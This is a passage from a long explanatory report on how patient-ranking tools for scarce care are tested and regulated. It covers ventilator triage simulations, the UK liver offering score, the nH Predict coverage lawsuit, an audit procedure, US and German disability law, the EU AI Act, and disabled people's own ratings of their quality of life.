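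Ranking by SOFA saved about 17 more people per 1,000 than drawing lots. This benefit is real but surprisingly small for a score that so many plans relied on. Part of the reason is that in about 7.5% of pairs neither patient would have survived, so even perfect predictions could have raised survival only to about 46%. Ranking by SOFA achieved roughly a sixth of that possible gain, and ranking by age achieved a little under a third.

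New York's rule did worse than the exact score because its bands are so wide. In Rochester, 86% of patients fell into the top band, so about three-quarters of pairs were tied and the tie was broken by lottery. Wide bands avoid choosing between patients on trivial differences in score, but a hospital that adopts them is mostly allocating by lottery and should probably disclose that.

The gain also depends on the size of the shortage. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, the age rule saved only about five more people per 1,000 than a lottery. Herington and colleagues suggest that in such a mild shortage, simplicity, transparency and public acceptance may matter more than the choice of score. They consider 29 lives per 1,000 a large benefit and compare it favorably with seat belts and flu vaccination. But that figure comes from the rule that ranks people purely by age, and they call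 that rule's legal status uncertain.

In this simulation, the rules that saved more lives generally saved more years of life too, so planners choosing among these rules would not have had to trade one for the other. The long argument among planners over which to prioritize may therefore matter less than it seemed.

The margins of error in these results are tiny, but they describe repeated runs with the same admissions and are of little use for predicting how the rules would do in another city. A hospital also couldn't confirm such a small gain from its own results. Researchers would need about 13,000 patients under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 36.3% and 38.0%.

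### When the rule takes ventilators away

Walsh and colleagues simulated New York's guideline with the step that Herington and colleagues left out, in which patients are reassessed and a ventilator can be moved from one to another. Their simulation used 674 patients from a New York City hospital system and started the shortage when 95% of the system's usual 263 ventilators were in use. The shortage lasted about 15 days, and 164 patients, nearly a quarter, were denied a ventilator or had one withdrawn under the rule.

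Of those 164 people, 44.4% had survived in real life, compared with 34.8% of the patients who received a reallocated ventilator. The rule would have taken ventilators from about 71 people who would have lived and used them to save about 53. The difference in survival rates narrowly missed statistical significance (*P* = .06), so the study doesn't prove that the rule would have cost lives, but it also doesn't support the idea that reallocation would have saved them.

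About 95% of the rationing occurred when the rule was used to reassess patients already on ventilators. Nearly half of the patients selected to go without a ventilator had been on one for at least a week and had either a moderately high SOFA score or a low one that had stopped improving. The guideline put them in its lowest category, yet 61% of them had survived. Half of the patients in the study needed a ventilator for at least 12 days, so a lack of progress after a week was often slow recovery. Rhode Island's plan had anticipated this problem for disabled patients.

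Missing test results caused the opposite mistake. The simulation counted missing organ scores as normal, and almost a third of the patients whom the guideline ranked highest on arrival lacked at least three of the six scores. Only 20% of these patients survived, about the same as in the lowest category.

The researchers then divided the lowest category by each patient's SOFA score on the day. With this change, the share of rationed patients who would have survived fell from 44.4% to 25.3%, although the number who lost a ventilator rose to 188. Even so, about 25 fewer survivors would lose a ventilator. But Walsh and colleagues designed and tested the change on the same patients, so another hospital might see less improvement.

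Writing the simulation also exposed gaps in the guideline. For example, it had no category for a patient whose SOFA score was exactly 7 when doctors first considered a ventilator, so the researchers had to choose one. A developer turning the guideline into software would also have to choose, and might not disclose the choice.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, Grand-Clément and Goyal (2021) applied machine learning to records from Montefiore hospitals to produce a triage rule, a short series of decision trees that staff could follow. In simulations on past patients, this rule led to significantly fewer excess deaths than New York's. But a hospital can't learn a rule from patients with a new disease until many of them have been treated.

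Rules that all sound reasonable can also rank different patients last. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied New York's guideline and one by White and Lo to 40,439 intensive care admissions. New York's guideline put 9% of them in its lowest-priority category and White and Lo's put 4%, but only 1.6% were in both. With treatment, 39% of New York's lowest-priority group survived, as did 56% of White and Lo's.

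### Results by race, and the lack of results for disabled patients

In the spring of 2020, staff at six Boston-area hospitals scored their intensive care patients in case ventilators ran out, but they never did. The score combined SOFA points with points for other serious illness or, later, for a short life expectancy. Riviello and colleagues used these scores to simulate a shortage among 244 ventilated patients. If 140 had gone without a ventilator, 76 people who actually survived would have died under the score and 88 under a lottery, though that difference could be due to chance. If only 30 had gone without, 8 such survivors would have died under the score and 23 under a lottery.

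But the two lottery figures don't fit together. A lottery should deny ventilators to would-be survivors at the same rate whatever the size of the shortage, yet 88 out of 140 is 63% and 23 out of 30 is 77%. If 63% is right, a lottery would have caused about 19 deaths in the milder shortage. The score would still have done clearly better, because it was good at identifying a small group of patients who would probably die anyway.

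The score put 15.2% of Black patients in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of everyone else. In the severe shortage, 18 of the 41 Black patients on ventilators (44%) would have survived with a ventilator but died under the score, compared with 58 of the 203 others (29%). In the milder shortage, the gap was small and could easily have been due to chance. As in the Yale hospitals, the score predicted death about equally well for Black and white patients, but the Black patients arrived sicker. A lottery did not consistently save more Black patients than the score did.

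In Rochester, the effect was the opposite. Black patients there were younger, averaging 56 years old compared with 64 for white patients, and every rule except the lottery gave them slightly or considerably more than their share of ventilators. The age rule saved about 102 more Black patients per 1,000 than a lottery, but only 4 more white patients. The gains under New York's rule were much more equal, at 16 and 14. Herington and colleagues point out that choosing New York's rule over the age rule for the sake of equality would result in many more Black and Hispanic deaths and save few white lives. A hospital can't tell from a study in another city which groups a rule will favor among its own patients.

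None of these simulations measured what the rules would do to disabled patients, even though disability groups had brought most of the formal complaints about the rules. Only five of Walsh and colleagues' 674 patients had quadriplegia, so a single death would change that group's survival rate by 20 percentage points.

*Simulating crisis triage*, published by Walsh, Zhu and colleagues in May 2026, describes a system for comparing eight approaches, including a lottery, first-come, first-served allocation, and rules from New York, Maryland, Pittsburgh, California and Saskatchewan. The system covers 2,365 patients, reassesses them as each plan requires, and runs each approach 10,000 times. The paper sets out the method and leaves the results for a later publication. The planned comparisons cover age, sex, race, neighborhood and existing illnesses. They don't include disability by name, though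 some existing illnesses will overlap with it.

The researchers also test the assumption that everyone without a ventilator dies, by letting 10% or 30% of the patients who would have survived with a ventilator survive without one. This is an improvement, but applying one rate to everybody mostly shrinks the differences between rules without changing their order. It would not detect the problem in the example of the moderately and severely ill patients, where those who needed the ventilator least were most likely to survive with it. A better check would assume that less sick patients are more likely to survive without treatment.

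### Ranking patients for liver transplants

A ventilator rule may never take effect, but donor livers are always scarce. On March 31, 2025, 781 people were on the UK waiting list for one, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the body that runs organ donation. Since March 2018, it has offered many of the livers from brain-dead donors to named patients, using a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score. The score is a patient's predicted survival over the next five years with the liver on offer, minus their predicted survival without a transplant. Unlike the ventilator rules, it therefore accounts for how patients would do untreated.

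In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues built the two survival models from registry data, then sensibly tested the allocation rule by simulating who would have received livers in a separate set of patients.

In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups argue that the score nonetheless disadvantages younger people and that its five-year limit underestimates how much they gain. A 30-year-old who would live another 40 years with a new liver gets credit for at most five of them. The groups also quote research from Edinburgh that modeled the score for patients with equally severe liver disease. For patients aged 60 or over, the formula predicted a median survival of 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one. For those aged 25 to 49, it predicted 861 and 1,573 days. The older patients had almost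 twice the predicted benefit, mainly because their predicted survival without a transplant was much shorter. That difference may be partly real, but the waiting-list data behind the predictions may also be biased.

The score leaves out much of what patients say about their own lives. Some liver diseases cause years of exhaustion or unbearable itching without an immediate risk of death. One patient, who received a transplant at 39 after more than three years on the list, wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." Another, who was 27 at transplant, had secretly planned suicide while waiting. The groups want quality of life on the waiting list to count. This would move a patient with a worse life up the list, which is the opposite of the effect of using quality weights to decide whose life to extend.

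The scheme already makes some allowance for these patients. It randomly assigns about one in ten of the livers that reach its non-emergency stage to a separate list for "variant syndromes," which includes people who need a transplant because of severe itching. Patients on that list can still wait a long time, as one of them told the groups.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, published in October 2025, reports that before the scheme began, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant in their first year on the list. Afterwards, 6% to 12% did, depending on the year. The best years were clearly better than before, but the scheme has not reliably kept this share below its old level, and the pandemic makes some years hard to compare. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly.

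Officials have accepted much of the criticism. A review committee set up to examine the scheme recommended that it stop using age as an unadjusted factor, consider quality of life, and let patients appeal, according to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to the draft report. The committee acknowledged that no well-tested way existed to measure quality of life for this purpose. The charity also complained that some changes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years. In December 2025, Manas announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. An I. A. Rowe also co-wrote the Edinburgh research.

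An allocation tool needs someone with the authority to correct it and a way to notice unintended changes. The monitoring reports describe two corrections that show why. In September 2019, updates to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which altered how many patients appeared as candidates for a liver. Officials removed it eight days later. In May 2023, after a discussion in the monitoring committee, they set one factor in the score, whether the patient was in the hospital, to zero.

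### nH Predict and care after the hospital

The insurer UnitedHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how much care patients will need after they leave the hospital, including how many days in a rehabilitation facility. It acquired the tool when it bought naviHealth in 2020. According to a STAT investigation described in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, managers set a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the number of days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, so an employee who followed the goal would have little room for their own judgment about the patient.

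Families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 over its plans' refusal to pay for care. The plaintiffs say customers paid for a claims-review process that UnitedHealth promised and then replaced with the nH Predict tool. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum denies this. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson says that the tool only helps inform families and caregivers about the patient's likely needs, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

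Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that in February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. In March 2026, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, he ordered the company to hand over internal records on whether it had designed the algorithm to override doctors' judgment. Those records could be more informative than any accuracy figure because they may show what the company told staff to do when they disagreed with the tool.

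The case is far from a verdict, and no court has decided whether nH Predict's estimates were wrong or whether they determined coverage. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to submit expert evidence on whether the case can proceed as a class action. In their August *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs objected to a new defense that UnitedHealth wanted to add. The motions on class status were still to come.

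Like the mortality models, such a tool can make its own predictions come true. If an insurer stops paying on the day the algorithm predicted, many patients will leave that day. To check whether the prediction was right, the insurer would have to find out what happened to patients afterwards, including whether they fell, went back into the hospital or paid for more care themselves.

### An audit procedure

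An audit should begin before the tool affects anyone. The hospital or insurer writes down what the tool is for, which version it is testing, and which results would make it stop. It then runs the tool on its own past patients, leaving out any whose data the developers used to build it, and compares the results with those of a lottery and its current practice. It should repeat the comparison under mild and severe shortages, and under different assumptions about how patients do without treatment. After every software update, it should rerun the same cases and look for patients whose ranking has changed.

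Groups defined by age, sex and race are the easiest to compare, but the audit should also cover people with different kinds of disability, such as those who don't speak, use a wheelchair, have an intellectual disability or are on long-term dialysis. Patients or their families can supply this information if the record lacks it. Patients with several missing test results are also worth checking as a group, given what happened in the New York simulation.

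The most useful comparison is among patients who survived with treatment, because it shows how often the rule would have denied treatment to people who could benefit. Suppose a rule would have denied treatment to 40 of 400 nondisabled survivors (10%) and 8 of 25 disabled survivors (32%). If the true rate were 10% for both groups, 8 or more denials among the 25 disabled survivors would occur by chance in only about one in 400 audits, so an audit can detect a large disparity even when one group is fairly small.

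For smaller groups, the auditor can copy a real patient's record and change only the disability. Comparing the two records would show, for example, how many extra SOFA points a patient gets for never having spoken, without waiting for data on deaths. This test works well for fixed scores. A language model may give different answers to the same case, so the auditor would need to run each version many times.

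As well as counting deaths among treated patients, the audit should follow people who were refused treatment or are still waiting for it, and record how long they waited, what happened to them and how they describe their lives. It should separate patients who declined treatment from those who were never offered it, since a database may list both as untreated.

Staff may rarely override a tool because it is accurate, or because they are rushed or have been told to follow it. To find out which, the auditor can ask clinicians to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's advice. If they disagree with it in 20% of cases but override it in only 2% in practice, either they change their minds when they see its advice or they don't feel free to object, and the auditor should ask them which. Auditors should also look into frequent overrides. In the UK liver scheme, one patient had been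 offered 34 livers, so the clinicians must have turned down nearly all of them. They may have had good medical reasons each time, but a pattern like that can also mean that the score ranks some patients highly for livers they can't use. Auditors should also check whether staff override the tool more often in favor of some groups than others.

Successful appeals prove that some decisions were wrong, but they can't show how many, because most people may never appeal. If an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, 20 patients appeal and 18 win, the 90% success rate is a poor guide to the other 980 refusals. The auditor should have independent clinicians review a random sample of those. If 15% of the sample were wrong, the insurer has probably made about 147 more mistakes that nobody challenged.

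The last step is to act on the results. The exact limits will depend on the tool, but some findings should stop its use however accurate it is on average.

| Finding | What to do |
|---|---|
| A stable disability lowers a patient's rank without evidence that it lowers their chance of benefiting | Stop using the score for the patients affected, and correct it before using it again |
| Patients who lose treatment have better prospects than those who receive it | Stop reallocating treatment under the rule |
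| The rule saves no more people than a lottery among local patients | Don't use it to ration treatment |
| The rule denies treatment to would-be survivors in one group much more often than in others | Suspend automatic ranking until someone has found the cause and corrected any error |
| Independent reviewers reject more refusals than the limit set in advance | Stop refusing requests on the tool's advice and reopen past cases |
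| An update changes rankings for reasons nobody can explain | Go back to the last tested version |

A hospital can't stop choosing between patients during a surge while someone repairs the software. It needs a replacement ready, such as a corrected score that staff can calculate by hand or a lottery among patients with a reasonable chance of survival. It also needs to name the person who can order the switch at any hour.

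## Checking a tool against disability law

A triage tool can save more people than a lottery and still be illegal, because disability law restricts the reasons for refusing treatment as well as the results. The two main statutes for US hospitals and insurers are Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Section 504 forbids disability discrimination by anyone who receives federal funding, which includes almost every hospital. Section 1557 forbids discrimination in federally funded health programs based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. In 2024, after settling the pandemic complaints about state triage plans, HHS issued detailed regulations under both statutes. The parts that matter most for triage tools are still in force as of December 2026.

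### Reasons a hospital may not use

HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024) contains the Section 504 regulation and the department's replies to public comments. The section on medical treatment, 45 CFR 84.56, took effect on July 8, 2024. It bars a hospital from denying or limiting treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, a judgment that the patient will burden others, or a belief that a disabled life is worth less than other lives or not worth living. When a disabled patient needs treatment for a separate condition, such as pneumonia, the hospital must offer whatever clinically appropriate treatment it would offer a similar patient without the disability.

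Doctors may still refuse treatment that is clinically inappropriate for a particular patient, judged by current medical knowledge or the best available evidence, but they may not refuse it because they think the patient's life isn't worth living. HHS gives the example of a man with Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia whose husband asks for a ventilator. The doctor would normally provide one but refuses, believing that life with Alzheimer's is of no benefit to the man. This refusal is illegal. It would be legal if the evidence showed that a ventilator was clinically inappropriate for him because of his Alzheimer's.

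This gives the patient's own account a definite but limited legal role. A hospital never has to treat someone who refuses. If the patient wants treatment, the hospital can't refuse on the grounds that their life is too poor to prolong, though it can refuse if the treatment won't work. A doctor may raise concerns about quality of life but may not use them to pressure the patient. HHS gives the example of staff who repeatedly ask a disabled patient to accept a do-not-resuscitate order when they would not keep asking anyone else. Software that prompts clinicians to raise the subject every time a disabled patient is admitted could easily lead to such repeated requests.

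HHS accepts refusals on grounds of futility when a treatment has no chance of achieving its physical purpose. It is much more suspicious of broader definitions that include quality of life, and a comment it received shows why. Doctors referred a 25-year-old with a developmental disability to a hospice unit after she became poorly responsive, apparently mistaking a treatable problem for her normal condition. A relative then mentioned that her behavior had changed suddenly, and a second opinion led to surgery on the shunt in her brain. She recovered and lived for many more years.

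The recorded remarks about Michael Hickson's quality of life are close to what the regulation forbids, but he died four years before it took effect. His hospital also maintains that no treatment could have saved him.

### Tools that discount added years of life

The next part of the regulation, 45 CFR 84.57, bars recipients of federal money from refusing people a service, or giving them a worse chance of getting it, by using a tool that values added years of life less because of a disability. The rule also covers tools they use under a contract or license, so a hospital can't avoid it by buying its score from a vendor.

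HHS did not ban the QALY. Researchers can still use it, and a health system can use quality weights to value a treatment that relieves pain or restores movement. The problem arises when the weights reduce the value of extra years. For example, if a patient would live ten years at a weight of 0.4, and a drug would give them twelve years at 0.6, the gain is (12 × 0.6) − (10 × 0.4) = 3.2 QALYs. Improving the ten years accounts for 2 of these, and adding two more years accounts for 1.2. The drug therefore scores higher in QALYs than in a simple count of life-years, where its gain is only 2. Some commenters argued that a measure with this effect can't be discriminatory, but HHS disagreed because the two added years still count as 1.2.

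The department also rejected the defense that a QALY figure is only one step in a longer decision. A composite score can break the rule if one component discounts added years and affects the result. In another of its examples, a state Medicaid agency has a study that lists prices for a drug calculated by several methods. The agency may use the prices from methods that value added years equally, but using the study's QALY price could be illegal.

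### What HHS wrote about shortages

The regulation covers the "allocation or withdrawal" of treatment but does not mention SOFA or set a time limit for survival predictions. Those subjects appear only in the replies to comments, where HHS took fairly firm positions:

- A plan may exclude everyone with a particular disability only if the treatment would be futile for all of them.
- A disability that does not affect short-term mortality should not lower a patient's priority. It can count if it would stop the treatment from working, or would kill the patient before discharge or shortly afterwards.
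- Hospitals may not lower a patient's priority because a disability is expected to shorten their life in the long term.
- Giving disabled patients lower priority because they may need more of a scarce resource can be discriminatory.
- Hospitals may have to adjust scores such as SOFA for disabilities that affect speech or movement, and allow some patients a longer trial on a ventilator.

These duties apply while a hospital is writing its plan, so a discriminatory rule can be a violation before anyone activates it.

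It is less clear how far the replies bind anyone. According to DREDF, HHS announced in April 2025, under a new administration, that the same document's remarks on gender dysphoria did not have "the force or effect of law" and could not be enforced. A hospital could make the same argument about the remarks on SOFA or long-term survival. A court might still find HHS's reasoning persuasive, but it would have to base its ruling on the regulation or the statute.

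### What *Texas v. Kennedy* changed

In September 2024, Texas and 16 other states sued to overturn the Section 504 regulation. They also argued that Section 504 was unconstitutional, but dropped that claim in April 2025. By 2026 the dispute was about the "integration mandate," a requirement to serve disabled people in the community, where appropriate, instead of in institutions. That June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that federal law imposed no such mandate on the states in their treatment of people with mental disabilities. HHS then stopped defending that part of the regulation and joined the five remaining states in asking for a judgment against it.

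The judge signed the judgment on September 23, 2026. Texas and HHS's *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) sets out the judgment's terms. The court vacated all of section 84.76, which covers integration, the definition of "most integrated setting", and four shorter passages on the same subject. According to DREDF, the judgment applies nationwide.

Sections 84.56 and 84.57 were not on the list and remain in force, as do the general duties to make reasonable modifications for disabled people and to avoid unnecessary criteria that screen them out. But the court did not uphold any of these provisions, because nobody asked it to rule on them separately. It dismissed the states' remaining claims without prejudice, so the states can sue again. Their complaint had asked the court to strike down the entire regulation.

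Two other federal actions have not changed the treatment rules. In May 2026, HHS's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed the deadlines for making websites and mobile apps accessible, which matters to anyone offering an AI advisor directly to patients. A December 2025 proposal (HHS, 2025) concerns gender dysphoria.

### Section 1557 and decision support tools

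The Section 1557 regulation has a rule for "patient care decision support tools," 45 CFR 92.210. *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the term includes paper flowcharts used for triage as well as software. The rule covers both a printed SOFA table and a large language model that advises doctors.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* bars hospitals and insurers from discriminating through these tools. They must also make continuing, reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each of those tools, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The American College of Radiology's 2025 advice to its members gives the compliance date as May 1, 2025.

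HHS judges "reasonable efforts" case by case, considering the organization's size and resources, what the tool is for, what the developer disclosed and how the organization evaluated it. A small clinic can probably rely on a vendor's documentation more than a large hospital system with its own data scientists can. Both should keep a list of their tools and the tools' inputs, and a record of what they did about the risky ones. The HHS Office for Civil Rights explained in a letter about AI that it regulates how providers use these tools, while other agencies regulate the tools themselves. A vendor's customers therefore carry the legal risk, so they have good reason to demand a full list of inputs before buying.

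It isn't always obvious which inputs "measure" disability. A field for wheelchair use clearly does, and the electronic frailty index probably does too, because it counts mobility problems and a need for care. The Glasgow Coma Scale was designed to measure brain injury, but for a woman who has never spoken, its verbal score measures her disability. A hospital that searched its software only for fields labeled "disability" would miss this. The ban on discrimination applies to a tool even if the search misses it, so it is safer to include SOFA, which uses the Glasgow Coma Scale.

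HHS has promised to enforce the rule, but it is hard to tell how actively it does so. A federal court vacated the regulation's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, and in June 2026 HHS announced that it would continue to enforce the protections against disability discrimination. But the College of Radiology warned in 2025 that HHS's intentions were unclear after the department reorganized and removed several compliance resources from its website. King & Spalding's *HHS Enforcement Restructuring Signals Compliance Risks* describes an office busy with health workers' rights of conscience, on which it has taken nearly 20 enforcement actions. Even if HHS does little to enforce the disability protections, hospitals still face legal risk because patients and their families can also sue, as Hickson's family did.

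### Germany and the European Union

Germany tried to put a triage criterion into law. In December 2021, after a complaint by people with severe disabilities, its Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the legislature had to protect disabled people from discrimination when intensive care ran short. Until then, doctors had only the recommendations of medical societies to guide them.

The legislature responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act, which the Library of Congress' *Germany* describes. Doctors could choose between patients only by their current, short-term chance of survival. They could not count disability, age or frailty against anyone. Two doctors, each with at least two years' experience in intensive care, normally had to examine the patients independently and agree. Once a patient had a bed or ventilator, doctors could not take it away to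 give to someone else, so the reallocation step in New York's guideline would have been illegal. The law applied only to shortages caused at least partly by an infectious disease.

Fourteen doctors, supported by their union, challenged Germany's federal triage law, and the Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in a decision published on November 4, 2025. The court found that the law restricted doctors' freedom to practice their profession, and that only the states, not the federal legislature, had the power to impose such a restriction. Two of the eight judges dissented. The court did not decide whether short-term survival was an acceptable criterion or whether banning reallocation was wrong. Its 2021 ruling still stands, so Germany has a constitutional duty to protect disabled patients but no federal triage law that does so.

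The states can now pass their own laws. As of April 22, 2026, Germany's main alliance of disability organizations, the Deutscher Behindertenrat, was still urging them to do so in its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*. The alliance wants uniform rules that keep the ban on reallocation and prohibit the use of frailty scales. It also wants to stop doctors from comparing the chances of patients who all have a real prospect of surviving, which would prohibit even ranking by near-term survival. It does not say how doctors should choose instead. In Persad's example of 200 patients and 100 ventilators, replacing that ranking with a lottery would lead to about 30 more deaths.

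The European Union's AI Act regulates triage software but does not set the criterion for ranking patients. Annex III lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among high-risk uses of AI. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. A system could meet all these requirements and still rank patients by QALYs. The Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it probably does not cover an ordinary SOFA calculator. Under Section 1557, however, the same calculator counts as a decision support tool.

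The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest. Developers should therefore confirm the date in the current text of the Act.

### Four tools tested against the rules

Suppose an American hospital wants software to decide who gets the last ventilator. In the table, a point is settled if the wording of a regulation decides it, or if HHS, triage planners and the main disability groups agree on it.

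| Ranking method | Settled | Arguable |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs | Illegal if a disability lowers the value of added years | Whether using patients' own weights would make it legal |
| Five-year survival | The regulations set no time limit | Whether HHS is right that it discriminates in an emergency |
| Unadjusted SOFA | The hospital must make reasonable modifications for disabled patients | Which points it must remove |
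| Near-term survival | Legal in principle | How soon after discharge is "near-term," and whether the prediction is accurate for disabled patients |

**QALYs.** Section 84.57 addresses the case of the wheelchair user who would gain 6 QALYs from ten more years while someone else gains 10. Patient-derived weights might narrow the gap to 9 against 10, and HHS declined to take a position on how analysts should obtain weights. But the wheelchair user's years would still count for less, so the hospital would probably lose a legal challenge. Counting every added year equally avoids the problem. Telling a language model to maximize "healthy life-years" is as risky as using a formula, since the rule covers any measure or tool.

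Imagine that one patient has a 60% chance of leaving the hospital alive but, because of muscular dystrophy, only a 20% chance of being alive in five years. A second patient's chances are 50% and 45%. Ranking by five-year survival favors the second patient, although the first is more likely to survive the emergency. The ranking doesn't discount the value of any year of life, so section 84.57 probably allows it. The objection is that the ranking uses a disability to deny treatment for a separate illness and screens out disabled people unnecessarily.

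HHS argued that long-term predictions are unreliable and have little to do with a temporary shortage. Better models could weaken the first argument. The second depends on the program's goal, and a planner who openly aims to save years of life could reply that long-term survival is what matters. HHS's replies suggest it would object to ranking patients for ventilators by five-year survival, which makes such a ranking a poor choice. The replies are a weaker guide to how HHS would treat donor livers, because livers are always scarce.

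**Unadjusted SOFA.** The regulations don't ban SOFA. But in its replies to comments, HHS used an example very close to the woman with cerebral palsy who scores 6 instead of 4 because she doesn't speak, and wrote that treating such an impairment as a sign of mortality risk would likely be discriminatory. Her case doesn't depend on those replies, because the regulation itself requires reasonable modifications. A hospital can refuse a modification that would fundamentally alter its program, but removing two mistaken points would hardly do that.

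The four kidney points for a patient on long-term dialysis are a harder case, because dialysis does raise the risk of death, and the hospital would need evidence of how much. In July 2026, HHS removed liability for unintended discriminatory effects from its regulations under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, color and national origin. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* emphasizes that the change applies only to that law. A dialysis patient can therefore still seek an adjustment because of a disability, but a complaint that the kidney points disadvantage Black patients has lost one of its main legal supports.

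**Near-term survival.** This is the safest of the four and the criterion Germany chose before the court annulled its law. HHS's phrase "shortly thereafter" leaves some doubt about patients likely to die within months of discharge, which a developer can mostly avoid by predicting survival to discharge. The hospital still needs current evidence that applies to the individual patient. A prediction based on the 1992 cystic fibrosis data would be hard to defend, even if it covered only a short period.

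## Obtaining the patient's own account

A hospital can follow every rule against discrimination and still get a patient's wishes wrong, because staff may act on what they assume the patient wants. Michael Hickson's wife says nobody asked him. Guessing is less reliable than asking because disabled people and the professionals who treat them often rate the quality of life with a disability very differently.

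### How people rate disabled lives

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people for *The disability paradox*. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% called their quality of life good or excellent, although most outsiders would expect their lives to be bad. The figure is easy to overstate, since nearly half of them did not rate their lives as good.

Locked-in syndrome is a more extreme case. People who have it are conscious but can't speak or move their limbs, usually because of a stroke in the brainstem, and many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. In *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association, asking them to rate their present life on a scale from −5, the worst period they had known, to +5, the best period before the syndrome. Of the 65 who gave usable answers,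 47 (72%) chose zero or higher, which the researchers counted as happy. The median rating was +3 in this group and −4 among the other 18.

The 103 people missing from the analysis may well have been less happy than those included. Patients who returned the form but left out key questions had more pain and less education than those who answered. Patients also needed a helper to complete the form, so some may have softened their answers. Everyone in the analysis had lived with the syndrome for more than a year, and many people die sooner. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) cites a death rate of 87% in the first four months when the cause is a blocked or burst blood vessel.

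Professionals tend to imagine life with a severe disability as much worse than the people living it report. Bagenstos used a study of this, *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (Gerhart et al., 1994), in the argument over ventilators. Gerhart and colleagues asked emergency staff at three trauma centers to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% of the staff thought they would be glad to be alive, while 92% of a comparison group of 128 survivors were glad. Another result was that 22% of the staff would want nothing done to ensure their survival, and a further 23% would want only pain relief.

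*Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) surveyed US doctors in seven specialties and asked whether people with significant disability generally have a better, equal or worse quality of life than people without disability. 82.4% answered "a little worse" or "a lot worse." Doctors who had a significant disability themselves, or a family member with one, answered much like the rest. Some respondents may have been thinking of poverty or inaccessible buildings, and the survey did not test whether these views affected treatment. But a doctor who believes that disabled people generally have a worse quality of life may be slow to ask a disabled patient about their own.

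The table shows how far non-response could have distorted each survey.

| People surveyed | Usable replies | Result | Result if everyone missing had answered the opposite way |
|---|---|---|---|
| French locked-in patients | 65 of 168 | 72% happy | 28% |
| Emergency staff imagining a spinal cord injury | 153 of 233 | 18% would be glad to be alive | 46% |
| US physicians | 714 of 1,225 | 82.4% rate disabled people's quality of life as worse | About 46% |

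The last column rests on a deliberately extreme assumption. Even under that assumption, emergency staff would remain far gloomier than the survivors, although the survivors' figure leaves out anyone who refused treatment and died. But happy patients could no longer be a majority of those who are locked in.

Some groups report much worse lives. Huttmann, Magnet and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of life and life satisfaction are severely impaired in patients*, visited 25 people in Germany who lived on a ventilator, connected through a tube in the windpipe, because doctors could not wean them off it after intensive care. Eight (32%) said that, in hindsight, they would have chosen to die instead. They included 6 of the 14 patients with chronic lung disease and 2 of the 11 with neuromuscular disease. More than half of the 25 had lost contact with close friends since going on the ventilator. An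 AI advisor that assumed every disabled patient was content would be wrong about many of these people.

A patient's rating of their life is also a poor guide to which treatment they want. In the German study, 21 of the 24 people who completed the interview called their situation lousy, stressful and massively impaired, but 17 said close relationships still made life worth living. Among the locked-in patients, only half of the happy group wanted doctors to restart their heart if it stopped. A program that inferred consent to resuscitation from a high rating, or refusal from a low one, would often be wrong.

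The wording of the question may also affect the answer. Rousseau and colleagues surveyed members of the same French association at about the same time as Bruno and colleagues. In Rousseau's survey, 67% of respondents would consider resuscitation, while 42% of respondents in Bruno's survey wanted it. Different people may have replied, but it is also easier to agree to consider resuscitation than to say you want it.

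### Do people's ratings of their own lives mislead?

Some philosophers and economists suspect that disabled people's ratings of their own lives reflect *adaptive preferences*, which are preferences people form to fit poor circumstances. In the best-known version, Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worried that people who are deprived for long enough stop wanting what they can't have, so their contentment is no evidence that they have been treated well. If disability works the same way, a patient's high rating might reflect lowered expectations more than a good life.

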